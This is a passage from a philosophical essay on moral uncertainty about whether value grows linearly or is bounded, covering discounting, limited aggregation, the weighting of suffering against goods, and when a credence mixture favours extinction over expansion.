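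The example shows how someone could reasonably take a tenfold inflation seriously, but it doesn't support a millionfold one. In a comparable case, MacAskill and colleagues reject as clearly implausible a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life in a rich country is worth a million times what utilitarians suppose.

### Views that grow at the same rate

When two views grow at the same rate, neither takes over. Each keeps a constant share of the sum, and the person acts on their average. Greaves and Ord show this for critical-level views. Suppose she has 40% credence in the total view, where the critical level is zero, and 10% in a view where it is α. A life with well-being w then contributes

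0.4w + 0.1(w − α) = 0.5(w − α/5),

exactly as if she had 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5.

The calculation assumes that a unit of well-being has the same value on both views. If it is worth ten times as much on the critical-level view, the contribution is 0.4w + (w − α), and the effective level rises to about 0.71α.

Greaves and Ord expect averaging to make little difference to the case for survival and settlement, because future people will probably be better off than the effective level. But they acknowledge that the conclusion could reverse if the extra lives are mediocre or if she has a lot of credence in very high critical levels. With α = 50, the effective level is 10, and each extra life at well-being 5 lowers the total by 2.5. With enough of these lives, the critical-level part outweighs any bounded view that favours expansion. Averaging also narrows the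 target slightly. If the best future has an average well-being of 100, an equally large population at 50 has half its value on the total view but 44% (40/90) with an effective critical level of 10.

### Linear views that want different uses of resources

So far, the linear views have mostly agreed about what to do with a star system. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this agreement will last. Today, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support better health. But a life designed for the most pleasure possible might become undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left to satisfy.

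In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a person adds up views that disagree in this way. She can choose 100 units of pleasure, 200 units of achievement, or a mix of 50 units of pleasure with 100 of achievement. If she has 60% credence that only pleasure matters and 40% that only achievement does, the options are worth 60, 80 and 70. At 70% and 30%, they are worth 70, 60 and 65. The mixed option's value is always halfway between the other two, so it can tie for best but can never be the only best option.

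The same is true of a universe. If each unit of resources has a fixed credence-weighted value in each use, the best plan puts every unit into the use with the highest value. Adding a bounded view changes only where the first units go. With 99% credence in a bounded view that values ordinary flourishing lives, and 1% in linear views on which such lives have no value, about five star systems go to ordinary lives and the rest go to the best linear use.

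How much is lost by dividing the resources depends on the growth rate. Suppose she has 51% credence in one view and 49% in another, both grow at the same rate, and neither gives any value to the other's favoured use.

| Growth of both views | Best division | Share of achievable value with an even split | Share if everything goes to the second view's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 51% and 49% | almost 100% | 50% |
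| Linear | All to the first | 98% | 96% |
| R² | All to the first | 49% | 96% |

With linear growth, the best plan is all-or-nothing. She should devote the whole universe to the first use, but if her credences shifted by two percentage points, she should devote it all to the second. Choosing the wrong one loses her only 4% of the achievable value.

The loss is much greater when one view's favoured use of resources is extraordinarily good by that view's standard. Suppose she has 10% credence in a view on which the best bliss is worth 1,000 per unit of resources, and 90% in a view on which the best satisfied lives are worth 10. Weighted by credence, bliss is worth 100 per unit and satisfied lives are worth 9. Every remaining unit should therefore go to bliss, and a universe full of satisfied lives has 9% of the achievable value, so the target is as narrow as it is on the less credible view.

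A single use that is fairly good on both views can beat both specialised uses, much as drug B beat the two complete cures in Jackson's medical case. If credence is split 51% to 49% and both views are on the same scale, this compromise has to achieve more than 51% of the best possible value on each view. With ten equally credible views, it needs only a little over 10% on each. All resources still go to one use, but that use may not be the best on any single view. If lives designed for pleasure and lives designed for satisfied preferences are as different as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, even 10% may be hard to achieve.

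A future can also score high on the mixture without being mostly great according to any of the views, because Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future relative to one moral view at a time. With two linear views at 51% and 49%, splitting resources evenly achieves 98% of the mixture's maximum but only half of the best possible value on each view, which falls just short of mostly great. With ten equally credible views that each value a different use of resources, an even split achieves the mixture's maximum but only 10% of the best possible value on each view. Giving everything to one use scores just as well on the mixture, with a 10% chance of being the best possible future according to the true view and a 90% chance of being worth nothing.

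## How a linear view can become bounded

Someone can count every flourishing life equally, wherever it is, and still hold that an endlessly growing civilisation has a finite total value, if she gives welfare less weight the later it occurs. Economists call this pure time preference. It is different from discounting money on the grounds that future people may be richer, or discounting the future on the grounds that humanity may die out first. A person with pure time preference thinks a pleasure matters less just because it comes later, even if it is certain to happen and feels the same.

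### A finite total

Suppose a civilisation expands at a constant speed, so that the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. If value in year t is proportional to t³ and the view discounts at a rate δ per year, the total is

∫ t³ e^(−δt) dt = 6/δ⁴, taken from t = 0 to infinity.

Without the discount, the total would be infinite. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the discounted value per year peaks after 3,000 years, and about 99% of the total falls within 10,000 years. At 1% a year, the peak comes after 300 years, and about 99% of the total falls within 1,000 years. The discounted total is finite because the speed of light rules out endless exponential expansion. If value could grow by 2% a year forever, a 1% discount rate would not make the total finite.

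A small society may still achieve very little of this finite total. Suppose the frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light, and there is one star system in every 250 cubic light years, roughly the density near the Sun. We can count in system-years, each of which is one star system flourishing for a year.

| Discount rate per year | Home system alone, forever | Added by expansion | Home system's share of the total |
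|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 million | 0.001% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5% | 20 | 16 | 55% |

On these assumptions, common-sense utopia is mostly great only if the discount rate is above about 4.6%. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts 1% as much as welfare today. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, puts the right rate between zero and very roughly 1%, and adds that nobody really knows.

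But even a low discount rate changes the mixture a lot, because it reduces the best future from 10^22 times the value of a small utopia to 100 times at a rate of 1%, or 100,000 times at 0.1%. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a bounded view that a small utopia satisfies, and 1% in a discounted linear view that gives this utopia the same value. The utopia then has about half of the achievable value at the 1% rate, and 0.1% of it at the 0.1% rate.

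Speed also matters on the discounted view. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, starting the expansion 693 years late halves its value, and at 1% a delay of 69 years does the same. On the undiscounted linear view, delays this short make almost no difference. A civilisation that spent a thousand years deciding what to do with the galaxies would have a good chance of a near-best future on the undiscounted view, but no chance on the discounted one.

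### Mixing discount rates

Now suppose that she has 99% credence in a discount rate of 1% a year and 1% credence in a rate of zero, and that the two views agree about the value of welfare today. In her mixture, welfare in year t has a weight of 0.99e^(−0.01t) + 0.01.

| Year | Weight compared with today | Part of the weight from the zero-rate view | Effective discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
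| 100 | 0.374 | 2.7% | 0.97% |
| 460 | 0.020 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 99.6% | 0.004% |

The two parts are equal after 100 × ln 99 years, or about 460 years. This is the formula for the marginal crossover, with time in place of resources. If a civilisation's volume grows with the cube of time, the zero-rate view accounts for more than half of the accumulated value after about 680 years.

Suppose 10^22 star systems each flourish for a billion years. On the zero-rate view, they are worth 10^31 system-years. At a discount rate of 1%, the whole future is worth a finite total of about 10^4 system-years. The zero-rate view therefore accounts for most of the value of that future at any credence above about 10^−27, and the finite total no longer matters much.

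Such a low credence would be hard to defend, because pure time preference has implications that few people accept. At 1% a year, a cataclysm four centuries from now matters only 37% as much as the same cataclysm three centuries from now. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) observes that almost nobody feels this way about the distant future. In the 2011 chapter, he adds that a notable minority of very distinguished economists want a rate arbitrarily close to zero.

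### Weitzman's result and its use in ethics

Weitzman's 1998 paper is about the interest rates economists use to compare the costs and benefits of long projects, such as limiting climate change. There are several possible scenarios, each with its own long-run rate. In each scenario, a dollar received in year t has a value in today's dollars, called its discount factor. Weitzman's main insight is that we should average these discount factors over the scenarios, instead of the rates.

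If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a dollar received in 400 years is worth 1.8 cents today in the first case and practically nothing in the second. The average is 0.9 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.17%. Using the average rate of 3% would value the same dollar at 0.0006 cents, about 1,500 times less.

The effective rate at any moment is an average of the scenarios' rates, with each scenario weighted by its probability times its discount factor. Over time, the discount factors of the higher-rate scenarios become negligible compared with that of the lowest-rate scenario, so the effective rate falls toward the lowest rate. The probability of the lowest rate affects only how long this takes.

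The result is about how far-future events compare with one another, and it allows heavy discounting before the low rate takes over. If everyone knows that the rate will be 3% for the first 200 years, every later benefit is divided by about 400 before uncertainty has any effect. Similarly, far-future welfare in the ethical mixture has a weight of only 1%, but it dominates because there is so much of it.

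The same mathematics applies to ethical views, but the inputs are harder to obtain. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of data on US interest rates to measure how much uncertainty about rates raises the value of distant benefits. No such record could measure how much later welfare matters. The 2011 chapter describes pure time preference as subjective and not directly observable, and Weitzman uses "degrees of belief" about it instead of estimates from data.

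Averaging discount factors also requires a common unit. For interest rates, that unit is a dollar today, which is the same in every scenario, but two ethical views need an exchange rate. If welfare today has the same value on both views, the zero-rate view outweighs the discounting view after 460 years. If welfare in the year 1,000 has the same value on both instead, this happens in the year 1,460, and welfare today matters 22,000 times as much on the discounting view as on the zero-rate view. For any fixed date at which the values match, the view with the lowest rate eventually outweighs the other. But if she scales the two views so that the best future has the same value on both, as range normalisation requires, the zero-rate view can never contribute more than 1% of that value.

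Uncertainty about extinction is closer to Weitzman's case, because it concerns facts and needs no exchange rate. A constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction shrinks the expected value of later years just as a 0.1% discount rate does. If there is a 1% chance that a civilisation spread over many stars faces no such risk, that possibility accounts for nearly all of the civilisation's expected value in the far future.

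She also doesn't need any credence in a discount rate of exactly zero. Weitzman notes that giving a zero rate positive probability would make his 2011 result trivial, so he assumes only that the probability density starts at zero and rises in a straight line as the rate increases. Suppose her credence is spread this way over rates from 0 to 1%. After the first thousand years or so, the average weight of year t is close to 20,000/t². Multiplying this by t³ gives a yearly value that grows in proportion to t. The total is then unbounded, although it would be finite at every rate she considers possible. To keep the total finite, her density has to fall faster than the cube of the rate as the rate approaches zero.

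### Limits on adding up small benefits

Large numbers also count for less if small benefits do not always add up. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many also think we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

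Voorhoeve explains both judgements with the principle Aggregate Relevant Claims, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. On this principle, we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

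Principles of this kind can be about goodness or about duty. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the difference with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers late, however many there are. An axiological limit on aggregation implies that no number of delays is as bad as the man's death. A deontic limit allows that enough delays would be worse than his death, but still requires the bystander to stop the train.

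#### Limits on goodness

An axiological limit caps only the value of minor things. For example, the total badness of delays might level off at half the badness of a death, however many delays there are, while two deaths remain twice as bad as one. Life in a distant galaxy is not a minor benefit to the person living it, just as life on Earth is not a minor benefit to us. A view that caps trivial benefits can therefore still be linear in flourishing lives, and on such a view common-sense utopia is as far from the best feasible future as it would be without the cap. The cap would matter only for a future whose value consisted of trivial pleasures.

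Moral uncertainty also removes the cap. Suppose someone has 99% credence that delays can never add up to more than half a death, and 1% credence that each delay is a millionth as bad as a death, without limit. If both views agree on how bad a death is, then on her mixture of the two it takes about 50 million delays to be worse than one death, compared with a million on the unlimited view alone.

A stricter view has no ceiling for delays but ranks any death as worse than any number of them. This violates the continuity axiom, because even a tiny risk of a death is worse than any number of certain delays. The view therefore has no von Neumann-Morgenstern value function to put into the mixture.

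#### Limits on duty

A deontic limit does not change the value of outcomes. Someone who accepts one can believe that the best future is 10^22 times as good as common-sense utopia, and also that she may not let someone die to make that future slightly more likely. The limit weakens her duty to aim for the best future, but it does not bring common-sense utopia any closer to that future in value.

She might still want to put the principle itself into the weighted sum, as a ranking of options. This may be impossible. Suppose, for example, that a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and consider three options.

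| Option | Claims it satisfies | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person with a claim of strength 100 | 100 |
| B | 3 people with claims of strength 50 | 150 |
| C | 20 people with claims of strength 10 | 200 |

In a choice between A and B, the claims of strength 50 are relevant, so B is better. Between B and C, the claims of strength 10 are relevant, so C is better. But between A and C, the claims of strength 10 are not relevant, so A is better. No assignment of numbers can rank B above A, C above B and A above C, so we have no values to multiply by a credence. The principle does select B when all three options are available, so we could score the options separately for each set. But then an option's value would depend on what else was available, and we would need a new exchange rate for each choice.

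Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, report that Patrick Tomlin and Alastair Norcross have criticised limited aggregation for violating transitivity and other principles of rational choice. Greaves and Ord's results exclude such theories for the same reason. Someone who gives these theories credence needs another way to account for them, perhaps by treating them as constraints on what she may do to bring about the best outcome.

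#### What the limits imply about the far future

Such a constraint could be strict. In Curran's main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He can instead fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill a hundred million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it raises each protected person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment makes each patient almost certain to survive.

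Curran argues that claims this weak aren't relevant to the patients' claims. She supports this with a test based on Voorhoeve's work, under which a claim is relevant only if a person could permissibly refuse to give up that much to save the other claimant. Most people think a man who sees a child choking should cross a road to help, even at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. So under this test, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to the claim of someone who faces near-certain death.

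One reply is that we should consider whoever would actually die without the research, because their claims are as strong as the patients'. This works if the risks are independent, since about 50 extra people would then die. In a catastrophe, however, either everyone dies or no one does, and Arthur can be almost certain that choosing the patients would not cause any deaths. Curran therefore discounts each of the hundred million claims by the very low chance that the research makes a difference, which again makes them too weak to count.

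This argument doesn't depend on the number of people at risk. Replacing a hundred million people with 10^30 wouldn't change the verdict, so the principle behaves like a bounded view in this choice. But if the research cut the risk by half instead of by one in two million, the claims would presumably be relevant and would add up without limit. The principle therefore gives large numbers either no weight or full weight, depending on how much we can do for each person.

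These verdicts seem wrong in more familiar cases. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. We can either remove the danger or save one sick man elsewhere. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet under a strict ban on aggregation, we must save the man.

Curran's best reply is to assess whole programmes of protection instead of single projects. With 2,400 such cities and independent volcanoes, there is a 70% chance that at least one will erupt, so a programme that protects them all will probably save lives. She acknowledges that a 70% chance of being saved is weaker than a certainty, and that useless projects could be approved as part of a useful programme. She also doubts that reducing catastrophic risks in the far future could qualify, because each project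 changes the probabilities so little that the programme would have to be impractically large.

Curran states at the start that she assumes a fixed future population and sets aside the value of bringing people into existence. This is the most important limitation for comparing small and large civilisations. Claims of this kind belong to people who will live and could live better, but the linear view's case for filling the galaxies is mostly about extra people. Curran leaves open whether they have any claim to be created.

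### Value linear in welfare but not in resources

So far we have assumed that a civilisation with twice the resources can produce twice the welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse question this in a footnote to the collected edition. A total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, might have better uses for a galaxy than filling it with happy lives. She might try to create an infinite amount of value. She might also engage in acausal trade with distant civilisations she can never contact, doing what they would want and expecting those that reason similarly to do what she wants. Or, if our universe is a computer simulation, she might trade with whoever is running it. Distant civilisations and simulators might control far more resources than we can reach.

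Each strategy has diminishing returns, because a sensible civilisation would start with the most promising projects and partners. Suppose it can try a series of independent projects to create infinite value. The first has a 10% chance of success, and each later one is half as likely to work as the one before. Together, they have about a 19% chance of at least one success. The first project provides 53% of that chance, and the first three provide 89%. If only the chance of infinite value matters, a view that is linear in welfare becomes bounded in resources.

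Trade can have a similar effect with finite amounts. Suppose trade is worth up to 10^24 well-used star systems, and its value follows the exponential curve with a saturation scale of 1,000 systems. The best plan uses about 48,000 of the 10^22 available systems for trade and the rest directly for good lives.

| Civilisation | Share of achievable value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 star systems, all spent on trade | 63% |
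| 10^22 star systems of the best possible lives, no trade | 1% |
| 1,000 star systems of the best possible lives, no trade | 10^−21 |

A civilisation can therefore have a mostly-great future with a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, provided it trades. This depends on its partners offering far more than it can produce itself. If trade were worth at most 10^20 systems, direct use would supply 99% of the value and the view would again be nearly linear in resources.

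MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such views still require very specific futures. In the example, even a universe full of the best possible lives isn't mostly great, and common-sense utopia falls far short. Civilisations would have to aim for something unusual, which few would do by accident. With diminishing returns, a civilisation no longer needs to use most of the available resources, but it still has to use resources in almost exactly the right way.

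They also doubt that the search for infinite value has diminishing returns, because this depends on how we compare infinite amounts. In ordinary cardinal arithmetic, doubling an infinite amount leaves it unchanged, so a civilisation that has created infinite value has no reason to create more. But Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, compares an immortal person who has two units of well-being every day with one who has only one. Both totals are infinite, yet most people would prefer the first life. Bostrom discusses rules that agree with this preference, and number systems in which one infinite quantity can be twice another. If a civilisation can keep creating larger infinite amounts, more resources may again mean proportionally more value.

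Cardinal arithmetic causes another problem for this route. Bostrom argues that the universe is probably infinite already, with infinitely many happy and unhappy people in it. If so, it already contains infinite positive value, and a successful project to create more of the same kind would add nothing to the total. The arithmetic that makes only the chance of infinite value matter would then make the project pointless. A total utilitarian could avoid this by counting only the value her own civilisation creates, but she would then be judging the difference it makes instead of how good the universe is.

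## When suffering counts without limit

People who think value has a ceiling are usually thinking of good things. They doubt that a billionth galaxy of happy lives adds much, but few of them would say the same about a billionth galaxy of torture. The bounded curve in the earlier calculations left suffering out. When we include it, the less credence a person gives the linear view, the less suffering it takes to outweigh the good in a vast future.

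### A ceiling without a floor

A view has a floor if no outcome can be worse than some fixed level. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a floor on the badness of suffering is hard to defend. Some philosophers think further suffering matters more when its victim is already badly off, and others think each further unit matters equally. There are few good reasons to think further suffering matters less because there is already so much of it.

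A floor also leads to strange gambles. Suppose a year of suffering for ten billion people would already bring the world very close to the floor, and a fair coin decides the outcome of each option.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 people suffer for a year | One person has one enjoyable day |
| B | 10^80 people suffer for a year | One person has two enjoyable days |

On a view with this floor, the extra suffering in B makes almost no difference, so the extra enjoyable day makes B better.

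Denying the floor also leads to a difficulty, because it means preferring a certain thousand years of misery to a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period of misery. Beckstead and Thomas find this roughly as hard to accept as the corresponding gambles on good things. They still think the case against a floor is especially strong, partly because seeking risk generally seems less reasonable than avoiding it.

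Moorhouse and MacAskill add that any meaningful floor seems implausible, however a view combines good and bad things. Separate aggregation totals the goods and the bads, applies a curve to each total, and then adds the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies one curve to the balance. In a world near the floor, more misery barely lowers the value under separate aggregation, so it would be better to add any amount of misery for the sake of a little happiness. Under joint aggregation, it would be better to toss a coin between vastly more misery and just enough happiness to cancel the existing misery than to leave the world as it is.

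A person who is unsure which theory of value is right can't easily keep a floor in her own preferences. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that credence in one theory without a ceiling generally removes the ceiling from her preferences, and the same reasoning applies to floors. The theorem assumes that she and every theory she takes seriously rank prospects by expected utility, and that she prefers one prospect to another whenever some theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero. The theorem doesn't require any prior way of comparing units between theories, but it also doesn't determine how large the weights are, so it can't show that the missing floor matters within reachable resources.

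### How many goods one bad offsets

To see how much it matters, we can put goods and bads into one formula. Let G be the number of star systems devoted to the best goods and B the number devoted to bads. She has credence p that goods count linearly and credence q that bads do. Total utilitarianism contributes to both credences, and views with a ceiling but no floor contribute only to q, so q is usually larger. With separate aggregation and the exponential curve for the bounded parts, the mixture is

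M = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−G)) + pG − (1 − q)(1 − e^(−B)) − qB.

Once G and B are both large, this is very close to

(q − p) + pG − qB.

The constant q − p is never more than 1, so it is irrelevant at cosmic scale. This leaves a linear view on which one unit of bads offsets q/p units of goods.

With p = 1% and q = 50%, one star system of bads offsets fifty star systems of goods. Suppose a civilisation uses all 10^22 reachable systems and devotes 2% of them to bads. The goods add 9.8 × 10^19 and the bads subtract 10^20, so the future is slightly worse than extinction. The break-even share is p/(p + q), or 1.96%.

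| Credence that goods are linear (q = 50%) | Units of goods that offset one unit of bads | Share of bads that makes the future no better than extinction | Largest share of bads in a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that every system not devoted to bads is put to the best possible use. In the mixtures without suffering, the bounded view barely changed how much a mostly-great future required. Here it makes the requirement stricter, because lowering p reduces the value of large-scale goods but not the disvalue of large-scale bads.

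The calculation assumes that a star system of bads is as bad, on the views that count bads linearly, as a star system of goods is good on the views that count goods linearly. If the first set of views scales bads by μ and the second scales goods by λ, the weight is qμ/(pλ) instead of q/p. In the example, λ = 1 and μ = 1/50 would cancel the effect.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, shows that the choice of how to compare value between theories can decide whether a future is better than extinction. He considers total utilitarianism and a moderate asymmetric view, on which a bad life weighs ten times as much as an equally intense good one. If the two theories agree about the value of bad lives, the asymmetric view gives good lives a tenth of the value they have under total utilitarianism. If they agree about good lives, the asymmetric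 view counts bad lives as ten times worse. With 50% credence in each theory, one unit of bads offsets 1.8 units of goods in the first case and 5.5 in the second.

One of Rozendal's imagined futures has 10^21 lives at a well-being of 1,000 and half as many at −1,000. Under the even mixture, this future is worth about 5 × 10^22 on the first reading and about −1.75 × 10^24 on the second. Rozendal objects that the first reading unfairly favours total utilitarianism, because an even split of credence can never give bads a weight above two. But if the two theories agree about how bad suffering is, that limit follows. Moorhouse and MacAskill's pairwise method, which assumes that theories agree about bads, supports the first reading.

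### Adding goods and bads separately

The choice between separate and joint aggregation matters even more than the exchange rate. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two futures. The first has ten units of goods and one unit of bads, and the second has five units of goods and no bads. Suppose goods follow the exponential curve and bads count linearly. With separate aggregation, the first future is worth almost exactly 0 and the second 0.993. With joint aggregation, the first has a balance of nine units, worth 0.9999, which makes it slightly better than the second.

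They use separate aggregation to argue that bounded views can have a narrow target too. Imagine a civilisation that fills every star system within reach and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources, or one star system's worth, to bads. Suppose the view has a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, and that one star system of goods is enough for a mostly-great future. One system of bads then takes the world more than halfway to the floor. With the exponential curve, the goods are worth 1 and the bads −0.632, so the future achieves only 0.368. Without a floor, the bads subtract a full unit and the future is no better than extinction.

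Even one part in 10^22 is as bad, in this example, as common-sense utopia is good. It could mean a hundred billion people living in misery at any given time. Denying that such a future is close to ideal isn't obviously fussy. It is harder to accept that all the happiness in the other systems can't make up for that misery.

On a view with a ceiling and no floor, a civilisation that can't eliminate bads also has an ideal size. If 1% of its resources always go to bads, its value peaks at about 4.6 star systems and falls below that of extinction at about 100. A little credence in linear goods can make further expansion worthwhile. With p = 1% and q = 50%, the goods in each further system add 0.0099 and the bads subtract about 0.005, so expansion is worthwhile at cosmic scale, though it wouldn't be if 3% of resources went to bads.

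Separate aggregation also requires deciding what counts as one good or bad thing. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* thought this made the method quite implausible, since the unit could be a moment, a life or a galaxy. Rozendal describes the same choice among asymmetric views, some of which compare whole lives and others moments.

Whether the unit is a life or a moment can matter a lot. Suppose every life in a universe-wide utopia is blissful except for 1% of the time, about ten minutes of each waking day, when it is as bad as the rest is good. If the unit is a life, there are no bads, and the future has 98% of the achievable value. If the unit is a moment, 1% of the universe consists of bads, and giving them fifty times the weight of goods leaves the future with 49% of the achievable value, so it just fails to be mostly great.

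### Netting bads against goods first

With joint aggregation, a view that has a ceiling and no floor gives a bounded value to any future that is good on balance and counts the shortfall in full when a future is bad on balance. The mixture at large scales is then

- about p(G − B) if G is larger than B,
- about −q(B − G) if B is larger than G.

The extra weight on suffering no longer appears in the first line. A future with 2% bads and 98% of the best goods, which was worse than extinction under separate aggregation, now has 96% of the achievable value. The weight of q/p matters only when comparing futures that are bad on balance with futures that are good on balance.

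Moorhouse and MacAskill object to joint aggregation because of what they call scale-tipping. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies full of goods and a million galaxies full of equally weighty bads. The balance is zero, so on a joint view this future has the same value as extinction. If one common-sense utopia around a single star would be near-best by itself, adding it makes the whole future near-best, even though the future still contains a million galaxies of misery. A tiny change in the balance shouldn't make so much difference.

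In the mixture, this objection is much weaker. With p = 1%, adding the utopia raises the value of the future from 0 to about 0.64, but the best achievable value is 10^20, so the future is still far from mostly great. Part of the objection remains, because at cosmic scale, improving one galaxy is worth fifty times as much if the rest of the universe is slightly bad on balance than if it is slightly good. Someone who finds separability attractive will dislike that, since the people in that galaxy gain the same amount either way.

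The commenter who objected to separate aggregation also proposed a view that avoids scale-tipping. Like the variable-value views, it multiplies average welfare by a concave function of the number of individuals, but when average welfare is negative, it multiplies by the number itself. Adding one happy star system to two million galaxies hardly changes the average or the number, so on this view the addition can't turn a worthless future into an ideal one.

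MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest view of this kind, though without the special treatment of negative averages. He agreed that it avoids scale-tipping but listed three problems. The view has to concern the difference humanity makes, since otherwise it is linear in practice. It also violates separability, and it probably gives near-term extinction a very positive expected value. The commenter agreed that these were important weaknesses and part of the reason for favouring the total view.

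### When the mixture favours extinction

MacAskill's third problem arises when a view limits how much value survival can add but not how much it can lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the same objection to joint views with a very low floor or none. On such a view, a very small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best one. They count this against such views, and find it strange that the most plausible views on which good futures are easy to reach should also be unusually likely to favour extinction.

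We can calculate when the mixture has this implication. Suppose humanity survives and fills the reachable universe. With probability r the result is bad on balance, by an amount D per star system, and otherwise it is good on balance, by an amount S. Extinction is the better prospect if qrD is greater than p(1 − r)S, which means that r is above

pS/(pS + qD).

| Credence that goods are linear (q = 50%) | Threshold for r if bad futures are as bad as good ones are good | Threshold for r if they are a hundredth as bad |
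|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0 | 2 × 10^−22 | 2 × 10^−20 |

The last row shows that if she is certain of a ceiling, almost any risk of a bad future makes extinction preferable. Giving the linear view just 1% credence raises the tolerable risk from 2 × 10^−22 to 2%. So when the linear part takes over, it makes common-sense utopia look like a failure, but it also removes most of the reason to prefer extinction.

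The exchange rate matters here too. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally credible views. Assuming the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on every view, extinction is better than an otherwise near-certain best future if the chance of the worst future is above one in 3,335. Under their pairwise method, the threshold is one in three.

Even above the threshold, the mixture ranks a common-sense utopia that stays in one star system and contains almost no suffering above both extinction and an expansion whose expected value is negative. Extinction is better than survival only if survival is likely to lead to the dangerous kind of expansion. The formula also only ranks prospects, and doesn't determine what anyone may do to other people to bring the better one about.

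Rozendal gives a separate reason why someone with a bleak view of the future might still want to reduce extinction risk. The dangers that could kill everyone could also cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and he argues that we should expect such a catastrophe to make the long-term future worse. If most global catastrophes would leave survivors, reducing these dangers could be valuable even when survival itself has negative expected value.

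### Suffering-focused theories and the total view

Greaves and Ord found that the total view overpowers any rival whose opposition doesn't grow without limit, and they doubted that many serious theories could avoid this. Rozendal argues that asymmetric views can. To show the appeal of these views, he describes Susan, who has a rather pleasant life until a kidnapper tortures her for weeks, and who then recovers and lives quietly to seventy-five. Many people doubt that the pleasant years can make up for those weeks. They may doubt even more that nineteen happy people can make up for one other person's lifelong misery.

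If good and bad lives are equally intense, a growing population makes the world worse on Rozendal's moderate view, with its weight of ten, whenever more than one life in eleven is bad. On the total view, it makes the world better as long as fewer than half the lives are bad. Between those limits the two theories disagree, but the stakes on both views grow in proportion to the population, so neither view comes to outweigh the other just because the population is large. The result depends on credences and exchange rates, as it does when any two linear views conflict.

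If fewer than one life in eleven is bad, both theories favour growth. Stricter views, on which only suffering counts, oppose growth whenever it brings any additional suffering. Rozendal sets these aside as implausible, and as theoretically uninteresting because they always favour extinction. But they still affect a weighted sum. Someone with 1% credence in the total view, 49% in a view on which only suffering counts, and the rest in views with both a ceiling and a floor gives suffering a weight of fifty, as in the earlier example. This doesn't apply to versions that give any amount of suffering priority over every amount of happiness, because they have no value function to include in the sum.

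Other suffering-focused theories concern what we ought to do. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) starts from the common belief that we ought not to create people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. On the simplest theory of this kind, we ought to minimise harm, where a person's harm is the largest amount by which she could have been better off, and not existing counts as zero. Suppose we could create two people with well-being 10 each and one with well-being −1. Creating them would harm only the third person, so we ought to create nobody. Since some future people will surely have bad lives, the theory generally favours extinction.

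Thomas avoids this by letting good lives offset bad ones without outweighing them. Creating the three people is then permissible, because their lives are good on average, but not required. Minimising harm means counting every bad life and giving no credit for good ones, while on Thomas's theory there is a reason against creating people only when their lives are bad on balance. This difference resembles the one between separate and joint aggregation with the ceiling set at zero.

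In Thomas's test case, humanity will probably have a great future with 10^20 lives, but there are small, equal chances of extinction and of a drab future in which lives are barely worth living on average. The present generation can do nothing, pay to replace the possible extinction with a great future, or pay the same amount to replace the drab future with a great one. Thomas examines four versions of his theory. All four forbid doing nothing if the drab future would contain enough bad lives. None requires preventing extinction, and two permit only improving the drab future. A person can therefore care a great deal about how the long-term future goes without thinking it important that humanity survives.

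We can't simply add these theories to the weighted sum, because they can imply that we ought to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But if someone used Thomas's offsetting idea to give a score of zero to a future that is good on balance, the idea would not count against that future when the total view favoured it. A harm-minimising view would count against it in proportion to the number of bad lives.

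### Equal weights and better odds

People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can turn the argument against floors into an argument against ceilings. Beckstead and Thomas offer a matching case with two options. The first gives you 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If you are close enough to a ceiling after 10^10 years, the first option is better, because avoiding the extra hour of misery matters more than gaining the extra happy years. Anyone who rejects floors because of the earlier coin toss should find this uncomfortable too.

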